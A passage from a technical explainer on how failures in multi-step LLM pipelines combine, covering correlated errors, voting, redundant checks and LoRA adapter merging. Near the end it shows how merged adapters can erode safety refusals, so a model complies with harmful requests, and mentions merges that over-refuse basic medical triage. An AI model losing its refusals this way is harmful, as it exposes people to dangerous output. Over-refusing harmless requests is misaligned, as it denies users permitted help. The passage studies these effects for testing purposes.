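If these rates hold in the live pipeline, then out of 10,000 emails, the extraction stage makes a mistake on 200, the decision model on 300 and the redactor on 100. The chain's failure rate depends on how much these groups of emails overlap.

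### The product rule, the Fréchet bounds and the chain rule

If failures are independent, a mistake by one part makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The shop can then use the product rule and multiply the success rates:

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.941

The chain succeeds on 94.1% of emails and fails on 5.9%.

The Fréchet bounds use the same three rates without assuming independence. The chain fails most often if the groups don't overlap at all, which gives 200 + 300 + 100 = 600 failures, or 6%. It fails least often if the decision model also fails on every email where another part fails. There are then only 300 failures, or 3%. The failure rate is therefore between 3% and 6%, however the parts depend on each other. For m steps with success rates p₁ to pₘ, the general form is

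max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(every step succeeds) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ).

Both ends of the range are possible, so the separate rates alone can't narrow it.

The chain rule gives the exact answer, but it needs different rates. For each step, it uses the success rate among runs in which every earlier step succeeded. Suppose the shop checks every stage's output on all 10,000 emails and finds these overlaps:

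| Parts that failed on the same email | Emails |
|---|---|
| Extraction stage and decision model | 100 |
| Extraction stage and redactor | 40 |
| Decision model and redactor | 50 |
| All three (also counted in each row above) | 30 |

The extraction stage produces 9,800 correct records. The decision model fails on 200 of those, which leaves 9,600 good runs, and the redactor fails on 40 of those, which leaves 9,560. The chain rule gives

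9,800/10,000 × 9,600/9,800 × 9,560/9,600 = 0.956,

so the chain fails on 4.4% of emails. Most of the numbers in this product cancel, leaving 9,560/10,000. The shop could have got that figure by counting the good runs. The chain rule can show which step to improve, but it doesn't predict the chain's failure rate from tests of isolated parts.

The chain rule uses the decision model's failure rate on the emails that the extraction stage gets right. That rate can differ from the 3% that the shop measured with correct records for all emails, because the emails that the extraction stage gets right may also be easier to decide. In this example, the rate on those emails is 2.04%.

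Bensalem and colleagues point out that engineers must estimate the conditional rates again from new runs whenever the model changes. Later steps are also harder to measure because fewer runs reach them without a mistake. If each of 100 steps fails on 1% of the runs that reach it without a mistake, only about 370 of 1,000 runs will reach the last step without a mistake.

### Short chains and long chains

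The table shows how the possible range grows with the length of the chain when each step fails 1% of the time.

| Steps | Lowest possible success rate | Success rate if independent | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 97.0% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |

Suppose a chain has 100 steps, each step fails in 1% of runs, and any failure makes the whole chain fail. The chain never succeeds if each step fails in a different 1% of runs, but it succeeds 99% of the time if all the steps fail in the same 1%. Testing the steps separately can't rule out either case.

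The product rule gives nearly the same answer as the worst case when the failure rates add up to a small number, as in short chains of reliable parts, because independent failures then seldom coincide. In the worst case, the chain's failure rate equals that sum, so a chain of 100 steps that each fail 0.1% of the time will succeed at least 90% of the time. Once the sum reaches 100%, the guaranteed success rate is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues show this with four parts that each succeed 75% of the time.

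A 100-step chain succeeds at least 36.6% of the time if each step fails at most 1% of the time after every possible sequence of correct earlier steps, not just on average. By the chain rule, the chain's success probability is the product of 100 conditional probabilities, each at least 0.99. This minimum holds even if the steps depend on each other.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to a procedure that checks the result of each step and retries the step if the check rejects it. All 100 steps of a chain are guaranteed to end correctly 95% of the time only if fewer than about 0.051% of the results that pass the check are wrong. Allowing more retries makes the procedure less likely to run out of attempts but doesn't reduce this error rate.

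Code that enforces a rule can meet such a condition after every history. Testers can't establish that a language model does, because they can try only a small share of the possible histories. Liu and colleagues don't test the guarantee in their experiments.

### Dependence in real chains

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured dependence in a chain of two agents, using 18,000 generated retail and financial tasks, some of which involved applying a refund policy. The first agent always used the model mistral-small-24b. The second used the same model, a smaller one from the same company, or one from Google. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had met its contract. The table gives the success rates calculated from their counts and the product of the two agents' rates.

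| Second agent's model | First agent succeeds | Second agent succeeds | Product | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b | 60.6% | 62.9% | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| ministral-8b | 60.8% | 49.2% | 29.9% | 48.1% |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 62.1% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 58.3% |

Multiplying the two agents' success rates gave a result 18 to 22 percentage points too low in every case. When both agents used the same model, the second succeeded on 98.6% of tasks after the first had succeeded and on 8.0% after it had failed, so its overall rate of 62.9% describes neither situation well.

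This kind of dependence is positive, meaning that the steps tend to succeed or fail together. The product rule then overestimates the chain's failure rate, but the same dependence makes a second agent less useful as a check on the first.

Part of the overlap probably comes from the handoff, because a bad result from the first agent gives the second a bad input. But agents that worked side by side without seeing each other's output also tended to fail on the same tasks, so the handoff can't explain all of it. The association was weaker when the agents used different models, and it made no consistent difference whether those models came from the same company. The models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of ability.

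Dependence can also be negative. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss, one succeeding on heads and the other on tails. Each succeeds half the time, so multiplying their success rates gives 25%, but they never both succeed. When both parts are reliable, negative dependence can lower the joint success rate only slightly. The extraction stage and the decision model both succeed on 95.06% of emails if they are independent, and on 95% in the worst case.

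Steps can affect each other even when their tasks are unrelated. Liu and colleagues report tests in which eight models answered two separate mathematics problems in one reply. On average, both answers were correct in only 8.2% of single attempts. The two answers shared a limit of 10,240 tokens, so a long first solution could leave too little room for the second. Measuring a model's accuracy with the whole limit available for each problem would miss this effect.

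A model's performance on separate problems can be a misleading guide to how it handles them together, as results for two DeepSeek models show. With eight attempts at the combined task, the 8-billion-parameter model got both answers right in at least one attempt on 30.4% of the pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so on 14.4%. When the models answered the second problem in a separate reply, the larger one scored 60.4% on it and the smaller one 51.2%. The comparison is rough, because the separate test allowed up to four tries and counted only the second answer.

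### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's mistakes can make its later steps worse because they remain in the text it reads. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Sinha and colleagues that compared histories with and without earlier errors. The errors impaired later reasoning, but less so when the model could think before answering.

Lin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in longer tasks. An agent using the model Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts, of up to 50 steps each, at 134 simulated household tasks. The software could calculate how many steps remained to the goal, and the researchers counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that number. They repeated the same tasks to compare attempts of equal difficulty.

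Attempts that had already gone wrong were slightly more likely to go wrong again, with a correlation of 0.035. Under a stricter definition that required each step to make progress, the correlation was 0.395. With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.265 under the strict definition and too uncertain to distinguish from zero under the lenient one.

Under the lenient definition, the product of the Qwen agent's step rates again underestimated how often every step was correct. Over 20 steps, the product was 49% and the actual figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

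A formula from the same study explains why a small correlation can matter late in a chain. Let p be a step's overall success rate, R the probability that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρ the correlation between this step's success and theirs. If q is the step's success rate when all earlier steps succeeded, then

q − p = ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R).

Suppose a step fails 1% of the time overall and ρ is 0.1. If R is 90%, the step fails on about 0.67% of the runs that reach it without a mistake. If R is 50%, it fails on about 0.005% of them. In the second case, almost all of the step's failures occur in runs that already contain a mistake, so they hardly reduce the chain's success rate.

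These calculations treat every failed step as final, but an agent can sometimes undo a mistake. In attempts with an error, the Qwen agent got back to where it had been before the error about 60% of the time, but it completed the task only 10% of the time. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps spent undoing errors, so an agent with a larger step limit might recover more often.

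### Overconfidence is a separate problem

Some systems prompt the model for a confidence score at each step and multiply the scores to estimate the chain's success rate. This estimate can be badly wrong even if the steps are independent. Suppose the score is 95% at each of four steps, but the model is right only 80% of the time at each step. The estimate is 81%, while the true success rate is 41%.

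Lin and colleagues separated the effect of overconfidence from that of dependence between errors by having a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. They found a positive correlation between errors in only one of the four versions of the test. In that version, overconfidence changed the estimate by 46.8 percentage points and dependence by 4.8. When errors are positively dependent, multiplying the true success rates of the steps gives too low an estimate of the chain's success rate, so dependence can't explain an estimate that is far too high. An engineer who gets such an estimate should check the model's stated confidence first.

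### Certifying a chain without assuming independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues build on a framework called Agent Behavioral Contracts, which divides an agent's guarantees into hard constraints, which it must never break, and soft constraints, which it may break briefly if it recovers. For the refund assistant, "never promise more than the price of the order" could be a hard constraint and "be polite" a soft one. Each contract also has three numbers, p, δ and k. The agent must keep every hard constraint for the whole session with probability at least p. It must also correct any soft violation larger than δ within k steps, again with probability at least p.

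The framework requires two agents to have matching types before they can be joined. It applies the joining rule for contracts, adding the handoff rules to the first agent's guarantee. The first agent must not be allowed to do anything the second's contract prohibits, and after the first agent recovers from a violation, its output must still meet the second's assumptions.

Multiplying the agents' success rates also requires that, when the handoff is acceptable, the second agent's chance of success doesn't depend on whether the first met its contract. The original framework assumed this without testing it. The two-agent experiment was meant to test it but couldn't have refuted it, because bad handoffs alone could make the two agents fail together. The tests with agents working side by side are better evidence that a shared weakness or a hard task can cause joint failures.

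Bhardwaj and colleagues' certificate replaces the assumption with measurements of how often parts succeed together. Engineers run the parts on the same tasks and record the success rate of each part, each pair and, if possible, each group of three. They then compute the lowest success rate the whole chain could have under any pattern of joint success and failure that fits those rates.

For the refund assistant, suppose the shop has measured the overlaps between pairs but doesn't know the number of emails, t, that all three parts failed on. Adding the separate failures gives 600, and subtracting the pair overlaps (100 + 40 + 50 = 190) leaves 410. This leaves out the emails that all three parts failed on, so the total is 410 + t. Since t can't be larger than the smallest pair overlap, it is between 0 and 40. The chain therefore fails on between 4.1% and 4.5% of emails, a much narrower range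 than the 3% to 6% from the separate rates.

The measured rates are uncertain, so the certificate allows for a range around each one. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on four agents that each attempted the same 717 tasks. On 53.3% of the tasks, all four succeeded. Using the rates for single agents and pairs, the certificate guaranteed a joint success rate of at least 24.6%. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this to 41.2%. Most of the remaining gap came from the limited number of tasks. If the measured rates had been exact, the certificate would have put the joint success rate between 52.7% and 53.4%.

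But all four agents had attempted every task, so the researchers could have counted the joint successes directly. On the same data, the usual confidence bound for a single success rate gives a minimum of about 50%, better than the certificate's 41.2%. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the direct count whenever engineers have run the whole pipeline. Their certificate is for cases where engineers have run groups of parts together but never all of them.

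Such cases are harder to find in a chain than among agents working side by side, as these four did. The certificate is valid only if the rates measured for different groups describe the same pipeline. In a chain they may not, because removing an early stage changes what later stages receive.

The certificate also assumes that the tasks are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues found little correlation between successive tasks, and when they allowed for more than they had measured, the guaranteed minimum fell by at most 2.7 points. However, they used software-generated tasks. The correlation could be much stronger if, for example, a shop received hundreds of similar emails after one faulty delivery. Like an end-to-end test, the certificate covers only the pipeline and mix of tasks that the engineers tested.

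Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence instead gives a single estimate for the whole chain, but that estimate can be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed an example in which three parts each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The fitted model gives a 39.2% chance that all three succeed, but the true figure is 33.0%. The model's lower bound should be correct 95% of the time, but it was correct in only 36% of simulations with 250 tasks. With 2,000 tasks this fell to 1%, because the extra data narrowed the range around the wrong number. The certificate's bound was correct in every simulation.

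The certificate's main limitation is that, for now, it is practical only for small groups of parts. Four parts have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, but 50 parts have more than 10¹⁵, far too many to compute. This rules out long chains, for which the separate rates are least informative. Engineers could certify smaller groups and combine the results, but Bhardwaj and colleagues haven't measured how much precision this would lose.

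## Adding votes and second checks

A chain fails if any of its parts fails. Engineers can add redundancy so that the system fails only when several parts fail on the same input. The usual forms are an extra check on the same output and a vote among several answers to the same question.

Suppose the shop adds two language models, check A and check B, that look for bank details in outgoing replies. Each misses 5% of the replies that contain them. Either check can stop a reply, so bank details get out only when both miss them. If p is the miss rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

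P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Relation between the misses | Both miss | Leaks per 10,000 replies with bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.25% | 25 |
| Correlated (ρ = 0.3) | 1.7% | 168 |
| Always on the same replies (ρ = 1) | 5% | 500 |

A chain of two parts that each fail 5% of the time fails between 5% and 10% of the time, so wrongly assuming that the parts fail independently does little harm. With two redundant checks that each miss 5% of errors, the same assumption can make the combined miss rate look 20 times too low. If each check misses 1%, the combined rate can look 100 times too low.

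### Programs written separately fail together

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently, so that a vote among their outputs could catch errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All 27 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

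The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring an angle, and more than one forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which would lead people to make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

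In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

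Majority voting still helped, cutting average failures from 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program produced more than half of all the single-program failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. A vote usually either removed the failures or left a shared mistake fully in place. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 68% never failed, while the others failed on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419.

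### Language models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

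Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions, since good models that give the same correct answer will all be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists this among the possible explanations for confident errors that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared, but the sample was too small to determine the cause.

A model is less reliable at checking another model's work when both make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

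Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted it. Giving weak models the same vote as the best one probably explains part of the gap, but models that got a question wrong also picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

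Using different models helps only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed.

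### A vote at every step

Voting works much better when shared errors are rare. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The researchers made each move a separate task:

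1. Code gives the model the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. Code discards any reply that is too long or has the wrong format, and counts every other reply as a vote.
4. Once one answer has k more votes than any other, code accepts it and starts the next step from the new position.

Let p be the probability that a vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. This is true of every such pair of sequences, which gives

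P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If the steps are independent, the probability of getting all s steps right is the probability of getting one step right, raised to the power s. For p = 99%, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1, and a lead of k votes raises them to 99ᵏ to 1.

| Required lead | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
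| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Waiting until one answer leads by 4 votes takes only about 4.1 votes per step on average, because the votes seldom disagree. A task 99 times as long would need a lead of only 5 for the same chance of success. Small steps are essential because votes add up only when whole answers match. With 1,000 moves per reply, the researchers' cost formula gives a total more than 10,000 times as high.

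The experiment used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that made roughly one error in a thousand on this task. With a required lead of 3 votes, it got every step right.

### What the vote depends on

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, so a high average accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time on all steps except one, where it is right only 40% of the time. With a lead of 4, the right answer wins that step 16% of the time, so the whole task fails at least 84% of the time. Requiring a larger lead makes this worse, because the wrong answer is more common at that step and becomes even more likely to win.

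Meyerson and colleagues checked for such steps by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, before code discarded the odd replies, more steps had two wrong votes than would be expected if errors were independent. One step took 18 votes. In published samples of its wrong answers, the model misread the order of the disks on one peg and chose the same illegal move, but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes between two answers. If code had compared only the moves, those votes would have counted together.

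The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each step has one right answer, which code can check, and the model needs only the current position and the previous move to find it. The prompt also supplies the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle, and they mostly leave for future work tasks in which the model must work out what to do.

Some of the refund assistant's work is similar, such as finding the order number in an email. That is a small task with one right answer, so several votes could well reduce the extraction stage's errors. Deciding whether a claim is fair is different because the policy may be unclear, the answer may depend on a long history, and nobody has a correct answer to check the live claim against. The voters also all read the same email, so a misleading one could lead them all to the same mistake.

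A vote also can't restore missing information. If the extraction stage drops the lamp customer's condition, thirteen models reading the resulting record would probably all approve the refund. The builder has to fix the interface between the stages before adding a vote.

### The Six Sigma Agent's figures

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, claim similar reliability for business tasks such as checking invoices and routing customer requests. They work for Lyzr, a vendor of AI agents. Their system starts with five votes per action and adds more, up to 13, if the answers disagree too much. They report that with this voting, models with a 5% error rate make 3.4 errors per million actions.

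According to an appendix, the figures follow directly from the binomial formula, which assumes that the votes are independent. The paper doesn't give a number of trials. Supporting 3.4 errors per million with 95% confidence would take about 880,000 error-free actions. The formula doesn't quite produce that figure either, as 13 independent votes with a 5% error rate each give about one error per million.

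The more serious problem is correlation. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. In their model of dependence, all the voters succeed or fail together with probability ρ, so the system's error rate is at least ρp, where p is the error rate of a single voter. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, that is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the rate they claim. By their formula, the system could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005, not the 0.99 they state.

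An error rate of 0.4% would still be a large improvement on 5%, if the correlation really is that low. But the paper reports that about 11% of votes were contested. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, at least two of the first five votes would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Either the tasks were harder than a 5% error rate implies, or the system sometimes counted equivalent answers as different.

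### Counting shared misses

The shop can find out how often checks A and B fail together by running both on the same replies. Suppose it collects 1,000 replies known to contain bank details, and each check misses 50. Nogueira and colleagues multiply the two failure counts and divide by the number of tests to get the number of shared failures expected if failures are independent, which here is 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5. If the shop finds 17 shared misses, the observed joint miss rate is 1.7%, and the true rate on replies like these is at most about 2.5% with 95% confidence.

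The test should include plenty of hard cases, and the shop should count them separately. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 replies are hard because the account number is split over two lines. Each check misses 41 of those and 9 of the 900 easy ones. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the expected number of shared misses is

41 × 41/100 + 9 × 9/900 = 16.9.

Both checks may have missed the same 17 replies because those replies are difficult for both, even if their training wasn't similar. If hard replies later make up 20% of the total instead of 10%, the joint miss rate will double to 3.4%, although neither check has changed.

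For a vote, the shop also needs to know how often the models give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this using pairs of answers, one from each of two models. It divides the number of pairs in which both answers are wrong and the same by the number in which at least one is wrong.

Very low joint failure rates are hard to confirm this way. It would take 1,197 replies without a shared miss to support the 0.25% rate that independence predicts, and about three million to support a rate of one in a million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Multiplying two measured rates doesn't avoid the problem, because that also assumes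 independence.

The counts also help in choosing a second check. Suppose check C is ordinary code that searches for account numbers and ignores line breaks. On its own, it misses 100 of the 1,000 replies, twice as many as check B, mostly because they use foreign formats it doesn't recognise. But it misses only 5 of the 50 replies that check A misses, so A and C together let through 0.5% of the replies with bank details, compared with 1.7% for A and B. Before choosing, the shop should also run all three checks on harmless replies, because each added check can stop some of those.

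## Combining adapters in one model

Votes and second checks combine the outputs of separate calls, so engineers can inspect each output first. Merged adapters produce no separate outputs to inspect, because both weight changes act together on every token. The refund assistant's decision model merges a refund-policy adapter with a house-style adapter, and different teams may have trained and tested them.

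### The LoRA update

A language model does most of its computing by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. Let W₀ be one of these matrices in the base model. LoRA leaves W₀ fixed and trains a change to it, which *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The matrix B is tall and narrow, with r columns, and A is short and wide, with r rows. Their product has the same shape as W₀. The number r is the rank, and α is a fixed scale. B is zero when training begins, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, A and B together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many.

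Merging two adapters with changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ gives W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂. Some software instead adds the A's together and the B's together, and then multiplies the sums. Leaving out the scale, that gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁.

The last two terms each pair half of one adapter with half of the other, and these halves were not trained to work together. Four adapters produce 12 such cross terms. *LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) found that adding the products usually works better.

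### Merging, switching and routing

An engineer can also keep the adapters separate. With switching, code loads one adapter for a call and replaces it before the next. With routing, several adapters stay available and code chooses one for each request, for instance based on the customer's country. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank adapters, notes that a service can change tasks quickly because the adapted models share nearly all their weights. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters from one base model.

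Switching and routing keep a test of a single adapter valid under the usual conditions on the prompt template and inputs, because the model runs on the weights the engineers tested, W₀ + Δ₁. But the router can fail. If it sends some German claims to the French refund-policy adapter, that adapter's test is still correct but doesn't cover them. Merging, by contrast, produces weights that neither team has tested.

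Faster ways of serving adapters can blur the distinction between using one adapter and combining several. *Empower Vision Applications with LoRA LMM* (2024) describes a system that adds one adapter to the base weights while also handling requests for other adapters. Those requests would otherwise run on both adapters, so the system subtracts the first adapter's effect from them. A bug in that subtraction would combine the adapters without the operator knowing. *LoRA-Switch* (2024) chooses adapters separately for each token, so several can contribute to one reply, and testing any one of them alone doesn't cover the result.

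### When separate effects add up

Engineers could predict a merged model's behaviour from tests of single adapters if the adapters' effects simply added up. Let f(θ) be a number that the model computes for one fixed input, such as its score for a particular next word, when its weights are θ. Let θ₀ be the base weights, and let τ₁ and τ₂ be all the weight changes that each adapter makes. For small changes,

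f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + g·τ₁ + g·τ₂ + ½τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + τ₁ᵀHτ₂.

Here g describes how f responds to each weight, and H describes how that response changes as the weights move. The terms with g are the first-order effects, and they add. The two terms with ½ each involve only one adapter, so tests of single adapters already include them. Only the last term involves both adapters. It is the leading part of the interaction, which engineers can measure exactly by running four models:

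interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

A very small network shows how the interaction grows. It multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. One adapter raises the first weight by 0.1 and the other raises the second by 0.1. Each adapter alone gives 1.1, so adding their effects would give 1.2 for the pair. The merged network gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, an interaction of 0.01. If each adapter instead raises its weight by 1, adding their effects would give 3, but the merged network gives 4, an interaction of 1. Making the changes 10 times as large makes the interaction 100 times as large.

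### Task arithmetic and weight disentanglement

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's weights. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding task vectors often gives a model several skills at once, and that subtracting one can remove a skill. They named the technique task arithmetic.

One explanation for why task arithmetic works was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that only the first-order effects matter. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They merged eight task vectors and compared the real network with its first-order approximation. For the smallest model, the real network averaged 71.4% accuracy and the approximation 57.1%. Task arithmetic therefore also relied on higher-order effects.

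They proposed that it works because of a property they named weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs. For two tasks,

- f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + τ₁) if x belongs to task 1,
- f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + τ₂) if x belongs to task 2,
- f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) for any other input.

If this held exactly, a test of one adapter on its own task would remain valid after merging. It held only partly in CLIP. After eight tasks were merged, the smallest model kept 76.5% of its single-task accuracy and the largest kept 88.8%. Fine-tuning a linearised version of the network raised these figures to 85.4% and 93.5%.

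The definition also requires the tasks to have separate inputs, as handwritten digits and satellite photographs do. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proposes a way to train for the property, but its definition still gives each task its own inputs. In the refund assistant, policy and house style don't have separate inputs, because both apply to every email. Refusing harmful requests doesn't have its own inputs either, because a harmful request can be about code, medicine or anything else another adapter covers.

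### Interaction in language models

Task arithmetic often improves the abilities of language models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged assorted fine-tuned models from four families and tested them on 16 benchmarks. Task arithmetic was the only method that reliably produced a model better than both the base and every model in the merge, even though several of the other methods were more elaborate and some were designed to reduce interference.

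Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured the interaction itself. For each prompt, they calculated the next-token probabilities that the merged model would give if the adapters' effects added exactly, and measured the distance from those to its real probabilities. They divided this by the distance between the merged model and the base. These are the average ratios on programming prompts for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters:

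| Merged with a code adapter | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|
| A random change of the same size | 0.4% |
| A maths adapter | 2.5% |
| A safety adapter | 8.5% |
| Another adapter trained on code | 9.3% |

For small shifts, this kind of distance grows with the square of the shift, so a ratio of 8.5% means the error in the additive prediction is nearly 30% as large as the merge's whole effect.

The amount of interaction also depends on the prompt. On programming prompts, the ratio for code and safety was 6.0 points higher than for code and maths. The difference was 7.6 points on general instructions, and the two pairs hardly differed on maths prompts.

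The gap between the two pairs also depends on the prompt template. It was 6.9 points on a set of public programming prompts, 0.3 points with the same prompts in the template used to train the adapters, and 12.5 points in a chat template the adapters had never seen. The adapters may still have been interacting when the gap was 0.3, because similar templates made the merge's whole effect 11 to 35 times larger, which lowers the ratio of interaction to whole effect even if the interaction stays the same. Engineers who test a merged model only in its training template may therefore miss an interaction that appears when another team uses a different one.

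These experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and mainly examined the first token of the reply. When Zhu and colleagues ran the code the merged models wrote, the results were too uncertain to confirm or rule out a similar effect.

### Perfect addition can still fail a test

Two adapters can each pass a safety test alone but fail it together, even if they don't interact. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request if an internal score is above 0 and complies otherwise. The base model scores 2.0 on this request, and each adapter subtracts 1.2. The model still refuses with either adapter alone, because the score is 0.8, but it complies with both, because the score falls to −0.4.

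| Model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | Refuses |
| With the first adapter | 0.8 | Refuses |
| With the second adapter | 0.8 | Refuses |
| With both | −0.4 | Complies |

The interaction is −0.4 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 2.0 = 0, so the effects are additive. A pass-or-fail test of the base model and each adapter separately records three refusals. It would give the same result if each adapter subtracted only 0.2, but the merged model would then score 1.6 and refuse by a wide margin.

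The margin is the distance between the score and the point where the behaviour changes. If the two teams had recorded margins, anyone could have calculated 2.0 − 1.2 − 1.2 = −0.4 before merging. Knowing that the model still refuses with each adapter alone doesn't guarantee that it will refuse with all of them merged, but a contract based on margins can. Suppose the shop wants to merge four adapters and allows 0.4 for interaction between them. If each adapter lowers the score by less than (2.0 − 0.4)/4 = 0.4, the merged model will still refuse.

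Tests of adapter pairs have the same weakness. If each of three adapters subtracts 0.8, the model scores 0.4 with any two and refuses, but scores −0.4 with all three and complies. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that scores for pairs can't rule out a conflict among three adapters. Adapters that each make the model slightly more cautious can also combine to make it refuse a harmless request. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports that simple merges sometimes refused to discuss basic medical triage.

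The score could be the model's log-odds of beginning its reply with a refusal. This is easy to measure on open models, but a model can start with a refusal and then comply. The margin also differs from prompt to prompt, so the contract covers only the prompts the teams measured.

Merged models can fail for reasons other than interaction between their adapters. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) removed the interaction from the internal calculations of merged models whose performance had collapsed. None of the lost performance came back, so the damage came from the adapters' separate effects. The experiments used mostly small Qwen models and didn't examine refusals separately.

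### What ordinary merging does to refusals

Zhang and colleagues trained four adapters on Llama-3-8B, for language understanding, maths, code and safety, and merged them using five existing methods. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model refused and the share of programming problems it solved within ten attempts. The top row shows the safety adapter and the code adapter, each on its own.

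| Model | Harmful requests refused | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single adapters | 91.6% | 50.8% |
| Merged by adding the products | 84.4% | 22.3% |
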